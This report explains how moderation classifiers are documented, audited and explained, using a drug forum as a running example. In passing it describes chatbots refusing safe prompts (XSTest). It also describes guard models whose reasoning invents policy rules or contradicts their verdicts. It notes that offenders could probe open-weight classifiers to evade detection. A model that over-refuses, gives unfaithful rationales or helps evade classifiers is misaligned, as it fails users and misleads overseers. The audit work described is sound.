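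Paid annotators usually label hate speech and insults, and they often disagree. HateXplain, a public hate speech dataset, has labels from at least three annotators for each post and includes their reasons. If a dataset keeps each annotator's label instead of only the majority label, a developer can see which posts people disagreed on. Experts are more useful when a label depends on specialised knowledge, such as when an investigator verifies an abuse image.

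The Allen Institute for AI had GPT-4 label most of WildGuard's training examples and had people label the separate test set. For Aegis, NVIDIA took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated replies with a Mistral model and had human annotators label the conversations, with a "needs caution" option for ambiguous cases. WildGuard's classifications of harm therefore roughly follow GPT-4's, while those of Aegis reflect how its annotators interpreted NVIDIA's categories. Both datasets are public, so the forum's operator can search them for "naloxone" and read the labels.

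Labels from a model are cheap and consistent, but a classifier trained on them inherits that model's mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe researchers who used Perspective API scores to label training data, then used the API again to grade the models trained on those labels. A classifier that had copied the API's bias against African-American English would do well on such a test, because the scores used to grade it have the same bias.

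### What belongs in a model card

Makers usually publish this information in a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limits. The researchers Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and it is now common for general AI models. A useful card for a safety classifier would let the drug forum's operator answer questions like these:

| Entry in the card | Question for the forum |
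|---|---|
| Intended use and definitions | Does "drugs" mean sales, or any mention of drugs? |
| Sources, dates and languages of the training data | Has the model seen forum slang and recent drug names? |
| Labels: who made them, instructions, agreement | Did annotators treat safety advice as harmful? |
| Errors at several thresholds | How many posts will moderators have to read? |
| Errors by language, type of content and group of people | Whose posts will it get wrong most often? |
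| Known limits and untested uses | Can it judge a reply without the post above it? |
| Version, date and list of changes | Do last month's test results still apply? |

A model card can leave most of these questions unanswered. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (ROOST, 2026) describes how Coop, ROOST's free moderation software, sets aside space for a model card beside every outside tool it connects to. If the vendor has supplied nothing, the moderator sees empty fields.

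### What commercial services leave out

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared the documentation of five commercial moderation services: Perspective API and those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Prices and speed limits were available for all five, but information about the models was much harder to find.

| Disclosed | Services, out of five |
|---|---|
| Price and rate limit | 5 |
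| Version of the interface | 5 |
| Date of the model | 2 |
| Version of the model | 1 |
| Type of model | 1 |

(The counts are safer to use than the names. The last four rows of the published table seem to list the services in a different order from its header, because PaLM 2, a Google model, appears under OpenAI.)

An interface version generally fixes the format of requests and replies, but the company can still change the model behind it. One of the five interface versions was a date in November 2017, so readers can learn very little from it about the model that processed requests in 2024.

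Some services also gave no clear definition of their categories, and some definitions didn't match the category names. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues had to work out which of a service's scores fitted each test set best. After finding frequent errors on posts that merely named a minority group, they asked providers to be more open about limits and to give better guidance on thresholds.

Perspective API was one of the better-documented services. Jigsaw published model cards, advice on thresholds and evidence of the model's bias. But Jigsaw did not document that the model scored only the first 501 characters of a text. In their later paper, Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective API was worse than its closed competitors. Researchers found so many faults in it partly because Jigsaw gave them so much to examine.

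A company that considers its data and labelling instructions trade secrets has a fair reason not to publish the full dataset, since a rival could train on it. But secrecy doesn't justify leaving the model card blank, because a competitor can't rebuild a model from a list of languages, a description of the annotators and some error rates.

Outside auditors can partly explain a classifier's scores without the company's help, but it takes many queries. The audit in *Lost in Moderation* took more than five million, and one analysis needed two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective API and Microsoft's service. The audit could show which words raised a score, but not which training examples were responsible. An auditor who saw the data under a confidentiality agreement could look for those examples and publish only the findings. Developers would have to trust the auditor, but that is better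 than having to trust the vendor.

### OpenAI's card for a CSAM classifier

The case for secrecy is strongest with CSAM, because possessing the training images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless published a model card for a CSAM classifier on November 16, 2026, the same day it announced the classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free for organisations that apply and can review and report what it flags. ROOST calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier.

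OpenAI trained and tested the model on data from past cases, which it had controlled access to through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This American nonprofit runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child abuse material. The card has sections on the model's architecture, the data's composition and handling, the removal of duplicates, training, intended uses and known limitations, and OpenAI could disclose all of this without showing anyone an image.

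OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline on a held-out set of images with known labels, which makes it possible to count misses. In the online evaluation, it estimated how the classifier would perform on images that users had uploaded. Abuse images are far rarer among uploads, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision can look very different in the two settings.

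The headline result comes from the online part. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of

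1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

This greatly reduces the work of the people who have to look at the flagged images. But the ratio alone doesn't show how good the classifier is. For example, if 100 of 1,000 images flagged by the old tool were abusive, precision rose from 10% to 19%, but if 500 were abusive, it rose from 50% to 96%. Finding "about the same number" also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

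Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but their results measure different things, so a platform can't combine them to forecast its own. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit reported that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall on one kind of material.

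### The gap between groups of children

The most important figures in OpenAI's model card are those broken down by racial group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

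The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of those in the other groups, a miss rate about two and a half to four times as high. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance unless the group was very small. With only 100 images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and the smallest gap is 23 points. According to ROOST, the card also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

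Rodriguez and colleagues infer that abuse of Black children could more often go undetected if the test set resembles real cases. They credit OpenAI with making the gap visible and say the company should investigate its causes and demonstrate an improvement. They also question the categories, because American racial labels don't measure how people look. Other vendors publish no comparable figures, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether they do better or worse.

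Camille François, who co-wrote the article, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect Coop to the classifier, so the article's praise for OpenAI is not independent. But the article also highlights the worst number in the card, which a simple endorsement would have left out.

A platform could use this information immediately to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or to rely more on user reports and other signals. But summary statistics can't reveal the cause. The training data may have included too few images of Black children, or the images may have differed in some other way, such as lighting. Someone with legal access to the images has to examine them to find out.

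### Liability, evasion and a shared test

Rodriguez and colleagues recognise that companies fear criticism or even legal liability if they publish such gaps. They reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that without disclosure nobody can tell which system protects children best. This is a good reason for the public to want model cards, but it is less likely to persuade a company's lawyers, because a vendor that never breaks down its results by race has no figure like the 61.3% to defend and may look safer than OpenAI.

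François, Mitchell and colleagues described this problem in April, seven months before OpenAI's card came out. They call it a tragedy of first movers, in which nobody wants to publish imperfect results while competitors publish none. Market pressure is also weak, since there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. They respond to the worry that a card would help offenders avoid detection by arguing that offenders probe systems anyway and that a platform should have several layers of protection. This argument works well for summary statistics, which give an offender little help in disguising a particular image. Releasing the model itself would be riskier, because an offender could test images in private until one passed.

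The proposed solution is a closed evaluation server. A trusted body, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, would keep a set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the body would run them and report error rates for each type of content and group of children. Developers would not need to hold the images, and all their results would come from the same test.

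This is the best answer to the problem of illegal data, and it would also reduce the disadvantage of being first. But vendors would have to let another organisation run their models, and the results would be only as representative as the image collection. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's, to perform quite differently, so one test set may favour vendors who trained on similar material. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

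### Silent updates

Even a complete model card describes only one version. If a company replaces the model behind a hosted service without telling anyone, the published figures and the thresholds developers chose no longer apply.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how this had affected research that used Perspective API. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that its makers had scored by September 2020. The makers had split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt for language models. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The number of whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to 5,228. A site that kept the same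 settings and removed everything scoring at least 0.75 would have removed only about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023.

How the dataset was built probably exaggerates the drop. It includes those 25,000 sentences because the 2020 model gave them high scores. That model had overrated some of them, and almost any new model would score those lower. The drop may have been smaller on an ordinary stream of comments.

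Small changes can still upset a comparison. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and this was enough to move 24 of them in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. It had written nothing new. The least toxic models hardly moved. (Many of those came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.)

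Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change and the company was trying to correct known biases. The 2023 scores may well have been more accurate. But users couldn't tell when the model had changed. Jigsaw announced updates through a mailing group but said it couldn't cover every one. If the drug forum's flags fell by half one week, the operator wouldn't know whether the dealers had left or the classifier had become more lenient.

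Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. A forum could similarly rescore the same 200 old posts each week. It wouldn't need to label them, because a clear shift in the scores of unchanged posts means that the service has changed.

### Pinned versions and open weights

A pinned version is a specific release that a developer can keep requesting after the company introduces a newer one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service for offering only one name, omni-moderation-latest, and being able to change the model under that name. The criticism seems too strong, because OpenAI also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, as available through its API. A developer who wants stable scores can request the dated version.

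Pinning lets the developer choose when to switch. The forum can compare the two versions on its own posts and adjust its threshold before the new one affects users. But the company still runs the model and can withdraw the old version.

Open weights remove that dependence. The operator has a copy of the file that nobody else can change or take away, and an outside researcher can run the same file to check a disputed result. But the operator has to pay for the computing and decide when the model is out of date, since a frozen classifier won't learn the street name of a drug that appeared last month. For CSAM, open weights would also let offenders test privately what the classifier misses, which they can't do now, so a hosted service with pinned versions is probably the better choice.

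A policy-conditioned classifier's verdicts depend on its policy as well as its model, so the naloxone exception changes them just as new weights would. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no better than they tracked model versions. The forum should therefore record the model version, the exact policy and the threshold together. EleutherAI's evaluation software is a good example to follow. Its contributors give each test a new version number whenever they make a change that affects results, and record the date and the reason.

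### When a service closes

Perspective API is now in its last month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. The company says AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. The service peaked in 2021 at 500 million requests a day.

After the shutdown, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a measurement made with the service. That affects many of the 241 papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found in their review of research using or studying it. To preserve some measurements, they have released the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They published each text's record number and scores but not the text itself, partly to respect the datasets' access restrictions. Anyone who wants to read the text behind a score has to get the original dataset, and some of the posts may be gone.

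The archive records how Perspective API scored those texts, but it can't score new ones. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta did the latter in 2022, when it moved Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

Forums may replace Perspective API with a different type of classifier. Discourse, which makes forum software, had a plug-in for Perspective API. Its staff now direct users to a plug-in for general language models and to decision models, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper. An old threshold won't carry over, because a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. A forum that still uses Perspective API should score a few hundred labelled posts with it before the end of December.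 It can then run the replacement on the same posts, use the labels to choose a new threshold, and see which verdicts change.

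## Explanations for individual decisions

When a classifier blocks a post that should have passed, the operator needs to know why before changing anything. Often no explanation is available, as participants in the Columbia Convening complained. François and colleagues suggest building on autoraters, language models that grade text and explain their grades. Any language model will write an explanation on request, but it is much harder to find out whether the explanation is true.

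### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the forum still uses the first draft of its policy, which has no exception for naloxone, and the classifier blocks the post "Spare naloxone kit, free to anyone who needs it". The explanation could take four forms.

| Kind | Example | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | "Drugs" | Change the threshold for that category or switch it off |
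| Cited rule | "Offers of drugs or supplies" | Find the line of the policy that needs an exception |
| Written reasoning | "Naloxone is a medicine, the policy counts medicines as drugs, and the post gives one away" | See that the definition of a drug is too broad |
| Highlighted words | "naloxone", "free" | Check whether the classifier reacts to single words |

An explanation should at least cite the rule applied to a post, because the person who wrote it can't argue against a label like "drugs" in an appeal. Even picking the right rule is hard, and the best model on RuleSafe-VL did much worse at it than human experts.

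Highlighted words usually come from a measurement rather than the model's own explanation. In the simplest method, software deletes one word at a time, scores the post again and highlights the words whose removal lowers the score most. If the score drops from 0.82 to 0.35 without "naloxone" but only to 0.80 without "spare", the classifier is reacting to the name of the medicine. This method also works for classifiers trained only on labels, which can't cite a rule. But it doesn't show why a word matters, and it can miss an important word if another word is enough to keep the score high.

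### Plausible and faithful rationales

A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the person reading it, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the verdict. Suppose the forum's classifier learned in training that "free to anyone" nearly always comes from dealers handing out samples, and it flags the naloxone post because of that phrase. Its written rationale, however, is that naloxone is a medicine and the policy bans giving medicines away. That is a correct reading of the policy, so the operator adds an exception for naloxone, but the classifier still blocks the post because it contains "free to anyone".

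Readers can't catch this by reading carefully, because that only tests whether an explanation is plausible. Even plausibility is hard to check automatically. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines passages that software picked out to explain how a model had classified cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When language models judged whether the passages were good explanations, most reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and 30 documents were too few to make even that result reliable. The expert's judgements were stable, but the models often disagreed about the same document.

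### Removing the cited rule

To test faithfulness, the operator has to change something and run the classifier again:

1. Run the classifier on the post with the full policy, and note the verdict and the cited rule.
2. Delete the cited rule, leave everything else alone, and run it again.
3. Put the rule back, delete all the other rules, and run it again.
4. Replace the whole policy with an unrelated rule, such as a ban on spam, and run it a last time.

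If the first run flagged the post, the other three can be read like this:

| Without the cited rule | With only the cited rule | With an unrelated rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | Pass | The verdict depends on the cited rule |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | The cited rule is one of several reasons |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | Another rule produced the verdict |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | The classifier is ignoring the policy |

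The operator can test a highlighted passage in the same way by changing the post. Replacing "naloxone" with "shampoo" is more reliable than deleting it, because an incomplete sentence may itself change the classifier's output.

A model that reasons in writing can give different verdicts on the same post, so each step needs several runs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this idea to explanations of language models' behaviour. An investigator proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove it, and measures how often the behaviour occurs before and after. The paper counts a claimed cause as true if the edit changes that rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. It doesn't assume that the investigators' written explanations are correct, even compelling ones, because many are probably partly wrong.

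The nearest thing to this test on a guard model is the deletion experiment by Li and colleagues, which DynaGuard-8B usually failed. In many of those failures, a rationale citing the deleted rule would have been correct about the policy and wrong about the classifier. (Li and colleagues deleted the rule that the item really broke, which may not be the one DynaGuard would have cited.)

Another way to test explanations is to replace them with irrelevant text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies a guardrail that predicts what an AI agent's next action would do and gives the agent that prediction as feedback. When irrelevant text replaced the predictions, the adherence to safety rules of an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B rose by 3.5 points, but its task completion fell by 10.5 points. The content of the predictions apparently wasn't what kept the agent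 safe, though it did help the agent finish its work.

### When several rules apply

An explanation can be true but useless to the person who receives it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family's assets are over the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by mentioning only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

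Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals by seven exact rule systems, which covered access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits. A program then checked whether any change to the facts cited in an explanation could have reversed the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, 92% to 99% of explanations from the five frontier models passed this check, compared with 23% to 70% from small open models. In these cases, whether an explanation gave a true reason was no better than chance at predicting whether it passed.

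The simplest remedy is to ask for every rule that applies. This raised the pass rate of the 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 points, but it didn't solve the problem completely. Without this instruction, even frontier models averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for concrete advice didn't help. Three small models told people specifically what to change, but following their advice exactly would have reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time.

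These models explained other systems' decisions, so the figures don't show how well a guard explains its own. But a product might well pair a fast classifier that returns only a score with a language model that writes the message to the user. The language model then needs to see the policy. Without the policy, the pass rate of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, fell from 97% to 58%.

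The study also suggests that, when using a language model to check explanations, it is better to ask whether acting on the explanation would work than whether its reasons are correct. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judge models gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations, and the marks barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna distinguished them almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One of the other judges scored only 0.67, so an operator would have to test a judge before relying on it.

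### Reasoning that doesn't match the verdict or the policy

Some guards give labels that contradict their reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, or find nothing wrong and label it unsafe. On the forum, the first error would let through a post that the classifier's reasoning had identified as an advertisement.

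The team trained a guard to avoid these contradictions and had an evaluator score how well its reasoning applied the policy and supported the verdict. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average score on prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39 (apparently out of 10), and F1 rose from 69.9 to 81.6. Another table in the paper gives the starting score as 8.39, so small differences probably mean little.

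A high score here doesn't show that a rationale is faithful, because the evaluator only reads the text, and nobody deleted a rule to see whether the output changed. The training method also raises some doubt, because the guard learned from example rationales that a stronger model wrote after seeing the correct verdicts. The team tried to address this by aligning the parts of the model that produce the reasoning with those that produce the verdict. Leaving out that step lowered F1 by about half a point and consistency by 0.3 points.

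gpt-oss-safeguard comes with an explicit warning about its reasoning. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied. The model might, for example, quote a ban on discussing doses that appears nowhere in the forum's rules. OpenAI deliberately didn't train the reasoning directly, partly out of concern for keeping it useful for monitoring the model. It gives no figure for how often the inventions occur.

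An operator can catch the crudest false explanations by asking for the exact wording of the rule and searching the policy for it. If the wording isn't there, a person should look at the post. A match proves only that the rule exists, so the operator still needs the deletion test to find out whether the rule affected the decision.

### The order of verdict and evidence

What a language model has already written influences what it writes next, so if it writes "unsafe" first, the reasoning that follows may simply justify that answer. In *SingGuard* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group describes this problem in its own guard for text and images. SingGuard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", then goes through the policy rule by rule, and then gives a final answer that can overturn the first. The team argues that ordinary training makes the first answer too hard to change.

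Its remedy is to change reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces several responses to each item and learns to favour the better ones. The reward depends on the final answer, with 80% for the right verdict and 20% for naming the right rule. The update leaves out the first word of each response, so training can reward reasoning that corrects a bad start without also reinforcing that start.

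Accuracy on a test with changing policies rose from 70.9% before this stage to 74.2% after it. The stage also used more difficult examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out the first word, or how often the reasoning had been a justification for a mistake.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured something closer to anchoring, though in models that judge summaries rather than in guard models. They showed five small language models two summaries with the same meaning, falsely labeling which came from a language model and which from older software. When they corrected the labels but left the summaries unchanged, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness and other criteria before deciding hardly helped.

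It did help to make the judges write notes with quotations first, forbid later edits, and derive the scores and the verdict only from those notes. The judges then changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time. The study reports no margins of error, but the difference is very large. A forum could adapt the method by having its classifier quote the words that make an offer before it gives a verdict.

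### Rationales that produce the verdict

A stronger way to tie an explanation to a verdict is to calculate the verdict from it. SafetyAnalyst, a research system from 2024, was an early example. For each prompt, a language model lists who could be affected and what harms and benefits might follow, with estimates of how likely, severe and immediate each would be. A formula with adjustable weights then combines the list into a score. In simplified form:

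score = w_harm × Σ (likelihood × severity) − w_benefit × Σ (likelihood × size)

Suppose someone asks how long to wait before giving a second dose of naloxone. The model lists one harm, a delay in calling an ambulance, with a likelihood of 0.2 and a severity of 0.8. It also lists one benefit, surviving an overdose, with a likelihood of 0.5 and a size of 1. These numbers are invented. With both weights at 1, the score is 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34, which is below an assumed threshold of zero, so the question passes. If a more cautious platform lowers the weight on benefits to 0.2, the score becomes 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 and the system flags the question.

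The operator can see exactly which item or weight decided the outcome. This explanation of the final step is faithful by design, because the score is calculated only from the listed items and their weights. The list itself is less certain to be faithful, because a language model generates it and may omit a benefit or exaggerate a harm for reasons that don't appear in its output.

SingGuard's rule-by-rule reasoning is a looser version of this. It marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable, and cites evidence. But the model also writes the final verdict, which could contradict the marks. A developer could prevent this by using ordinary code to compute the verdict from the marks, including any exceptions.

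Writing out its reasoning slows a classifier down. *SingGuard* reports 7.28 seconds per item with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds without it. Full reasoning took 17 times as long but raised accuracy under changing policies by only 2.2 points, from 72.0% to 74.2%. On chatbots' replies, it did slightly worse, with an F1 of 87.0 against 87.7 without reasoning. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the model has low confidence in its first word, reached 73.8% accuracy under changing policies and took 0.67 seconds per item.

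The hybrid mode achieves good accuracy for the time it takes, but it does poorly at providing explanations. If each fully reasoned item took the usual 7.28 seconds, at most about 9% of items received any reasoning, and the rest got a single word. LPG has a similar drawback because its steps are hidden.

The forum could instead ask for reasons only when a user appeals. That would take little compute, but the explanation would come from a second run and might not explain the first run's verdict. If the second run reaches a different verdict, a moderator should decide.

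### Telling users under EU law

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services with users in the European Union, including small forums, to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The requirement covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. It has exceptions, such as for high-volume deceptive commercial content. A filter that blocks a prompt to a chatbot probably falls outside the article in most cases, because the article deals with content that a service hosts for its users.

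The statement has to cover several things, and a classifier can supply only some of them:

| Required information | Can a classifier's rationale supply it? |
|---|---|
| The restriction, with its duration and territory where relevant | No, the platform has to add it |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Only if the rationale is faithful |
| Any use of automated means | No, the platform has to add it |
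| The law or term, and why the content breaks it | Yes, with a cited rule and a sound reason |
| How to contest the decision | No, the platform has to add it |

A category label alone would clearly not be enough. A cited rule with a sentence of reasoning could satisfy the fourth row even if something else had triggered the classifier, because the sentence would still explain why the post breaks the rule. The second row is harder to satisfy because the article requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision", which an invented rationale would misstate. This is mostly resolved if a moderator reviews the post and adopts the reason as their own.

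*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the right standard for an explanation depends partly on its purpose and on the disclosure rules that apply. Its example is the notice a US bank sends when it refuses credit. An Article 17 statement has a fairly clear purpose, because it must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision effectively. A statement that names only one of three broken rules serves that purpose badly, as the housing example shows. But naming every rule shows a dealer more of what to reword, a risk Arunkumar V acknowledges for access-control systems. The law requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible, which leaves platforms some room to withhold details of how they detect dealers.

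For the naloxone post, the forum might write: "We removed your post because it gives away a medicine, which our rule on drug offers bans. Software flagged it and a moderator confirmed the decision. You can appeal by replying to this message, or go to an out-of-court dispute body or a court." If the user appeals, Article 20 bars platforms larger than a small business from deciding the complaint by automated means alone and requires them to have qualified staff supervise the decision.

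## Probing the decision boundary with paired inputs

If a classifier gives no explanation, or one its operator doesn't trust, the operator can still find out what it reacts to by writing two posts that differ in one respect and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, that one difference was enough to cross the decision boundary. This method needs only the verdicts, so a forum or a journalist can use it to test a service that discloses nothing else about its classifier.

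A single pair shows only one point on the boundary, so a tester writes many pairs, groups them by what changed (the purpose of the post, the person it mentions, the dialect or the language) and counts the wrong verdicts in each group. The policy stays fixed while the post changes, which is the reverse of testing whether a classifier follows a changed policy.

### HateCheck and XSTest

*HateCheck* (2020) applied this method to hate speech. Its 3,728 short English test cases are divided into 29 tests, each covering one kind of expression. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as hate phrased as a question. The other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, and every harmless case is a minimal edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 173 cases in which someone quotes hate speech to condemn it. A classifier that reacts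 to hateful words without checking how the writer uses them will flag these cases.

*XSTest* (2023) applied the idea to chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 unsafe contrasts. One safe prompt is about killing a Python process (stopping a running program), and its contrast is about killing a person. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Researchers now also use XSTest to test classifiers, although every prompt is a single English sentence.

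Some makers also train on pairs, so that a model can't rely only on words such as "firearm". *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful prompts with 155,769 generated harmless ones, which keep the topic and alarming vocabulary and change only the intent.

### Four pairs for the forum

The drug forum could start with four pairs. The verdicts in the last column are invented. (1 means flag and 0 means pass.)

| What changes | First post | Second post | Correct | Classifier |
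|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "I've got ten pills to sell" | "I've got ten pills to test" | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Person | "My English flatmate took too much, what do I do?" | "My Nigerian flatmate took too much, what do I do?" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dialect | "He isn't waking up, should I give more naloxone?" | "He ain't wakin up, should I give more naloxone?" | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Language | "Ten pills for sale, message me" | "Vendo diez pastillas, escríbeme" | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

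This classifier doesn't distinguish selling pills from testing them. It also blocks a plea for help because of the writer's spelling and misses a sales offer in Spanish.

A single failed pair could be an accident, so the operator should write perhaps 25 for each kind of change. Suppose the verdicts differ in six of the 25 dialect pairs. If the classifier flagged only the dialect version three times and only the standard version three times, random noise could explain it. If it flagged only the dialect version all six times, noise is a poor explanation, because six differences would all go the same way with a probability of only

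2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

Several audits use McNemar's test, which is based on the same reasoning and counts only pairs whose verdicts differ. The operator should also submit some posts twice, unchanged, to measure how often the verdict varies.

Scores are more informative than verdicts, if the service returns them. At a threshold of 0.5, two posts that score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite verdicts, though the classifier barely distinguishes them. Verdicts also don't show the large effect of a change that raises a post's score from 0.55 to 0.95, because both scores are above the threshold.

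### Words for groups of people

The best-known early finding was that a classifier learns to treat an identity term, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as a sign of abuse if the term appears mostly in abusive training comments. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), traces this finding to 2018 work by Dixon and colleagues, some of them from Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API. Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring the effect with synthetic sentences. When HateCheck's makers later tested Perspective API, it did better than the research models but still had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech.

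Hartmann and colleagues found the same weakness in five commercial services in *Lost in Moderation*. The table gives results for two of their four datasets. ToxiGen contains a lot of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, and a language model wrote much of it. HateXplain consists of short posts with more explicit language.

| Service | ToxiGen: false alarms / misses | HateXplain: false alarms / misses |
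|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 44% / 20% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective API | 1% / 75% | 42% / 21% |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful. Its published accuracy of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%.)

Every service missed more on ToxiGen and raised more false alarms on HateXplain. Both follow if the services look for certain words. But the two datasets differ in many ways, so Hartmann and colleagues also ran a paired test. They replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence alone. This gave 25,738 pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For each pair they computed

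gap = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

so a negative gap means that the minority term raised the score. The mean gap was −0.24 for "gay", enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Gaps were small for terms for women and Black people, and terms for Latin Americans often scored lower than their white counterparts. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. HateXplain itself suggests where such gaps come from, since 85% of its sentences with a neutral term for one of these groups had a hate label.

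Google's service had extreme false-alarm rates for some groups, but in the paired test its scores didn't rise much when "Muslim" replaced a majority term. Hartmann and colleagues therefore suspect that other words in those sentences, such as "Islam", caused the false alarms.

They then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Neutral sentences that mention a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but 6% of Perspective API's. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. They thought that 13% of Perspective API's false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were in fact hateful, so some of the errors in the table are labeling mistakes.

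*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four services: OpenAI's, Perspective API, Google's and Clarifai's. Its main fairness measure is the difference between two groups in the share of comments that a service flags. OpenAI's service was the least fair, with a gap of 13 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about other sexual orientations. This is weaker evidence than a swap, because the two sets of comments differed in more than the group they mentioned. If people write more abuse about gay people, an accurate classifier will flag more of those comments and look unfair. A classifier that flags comments by coin toss also scores very well on this measure, and the paper used one as its baseline for fairness.

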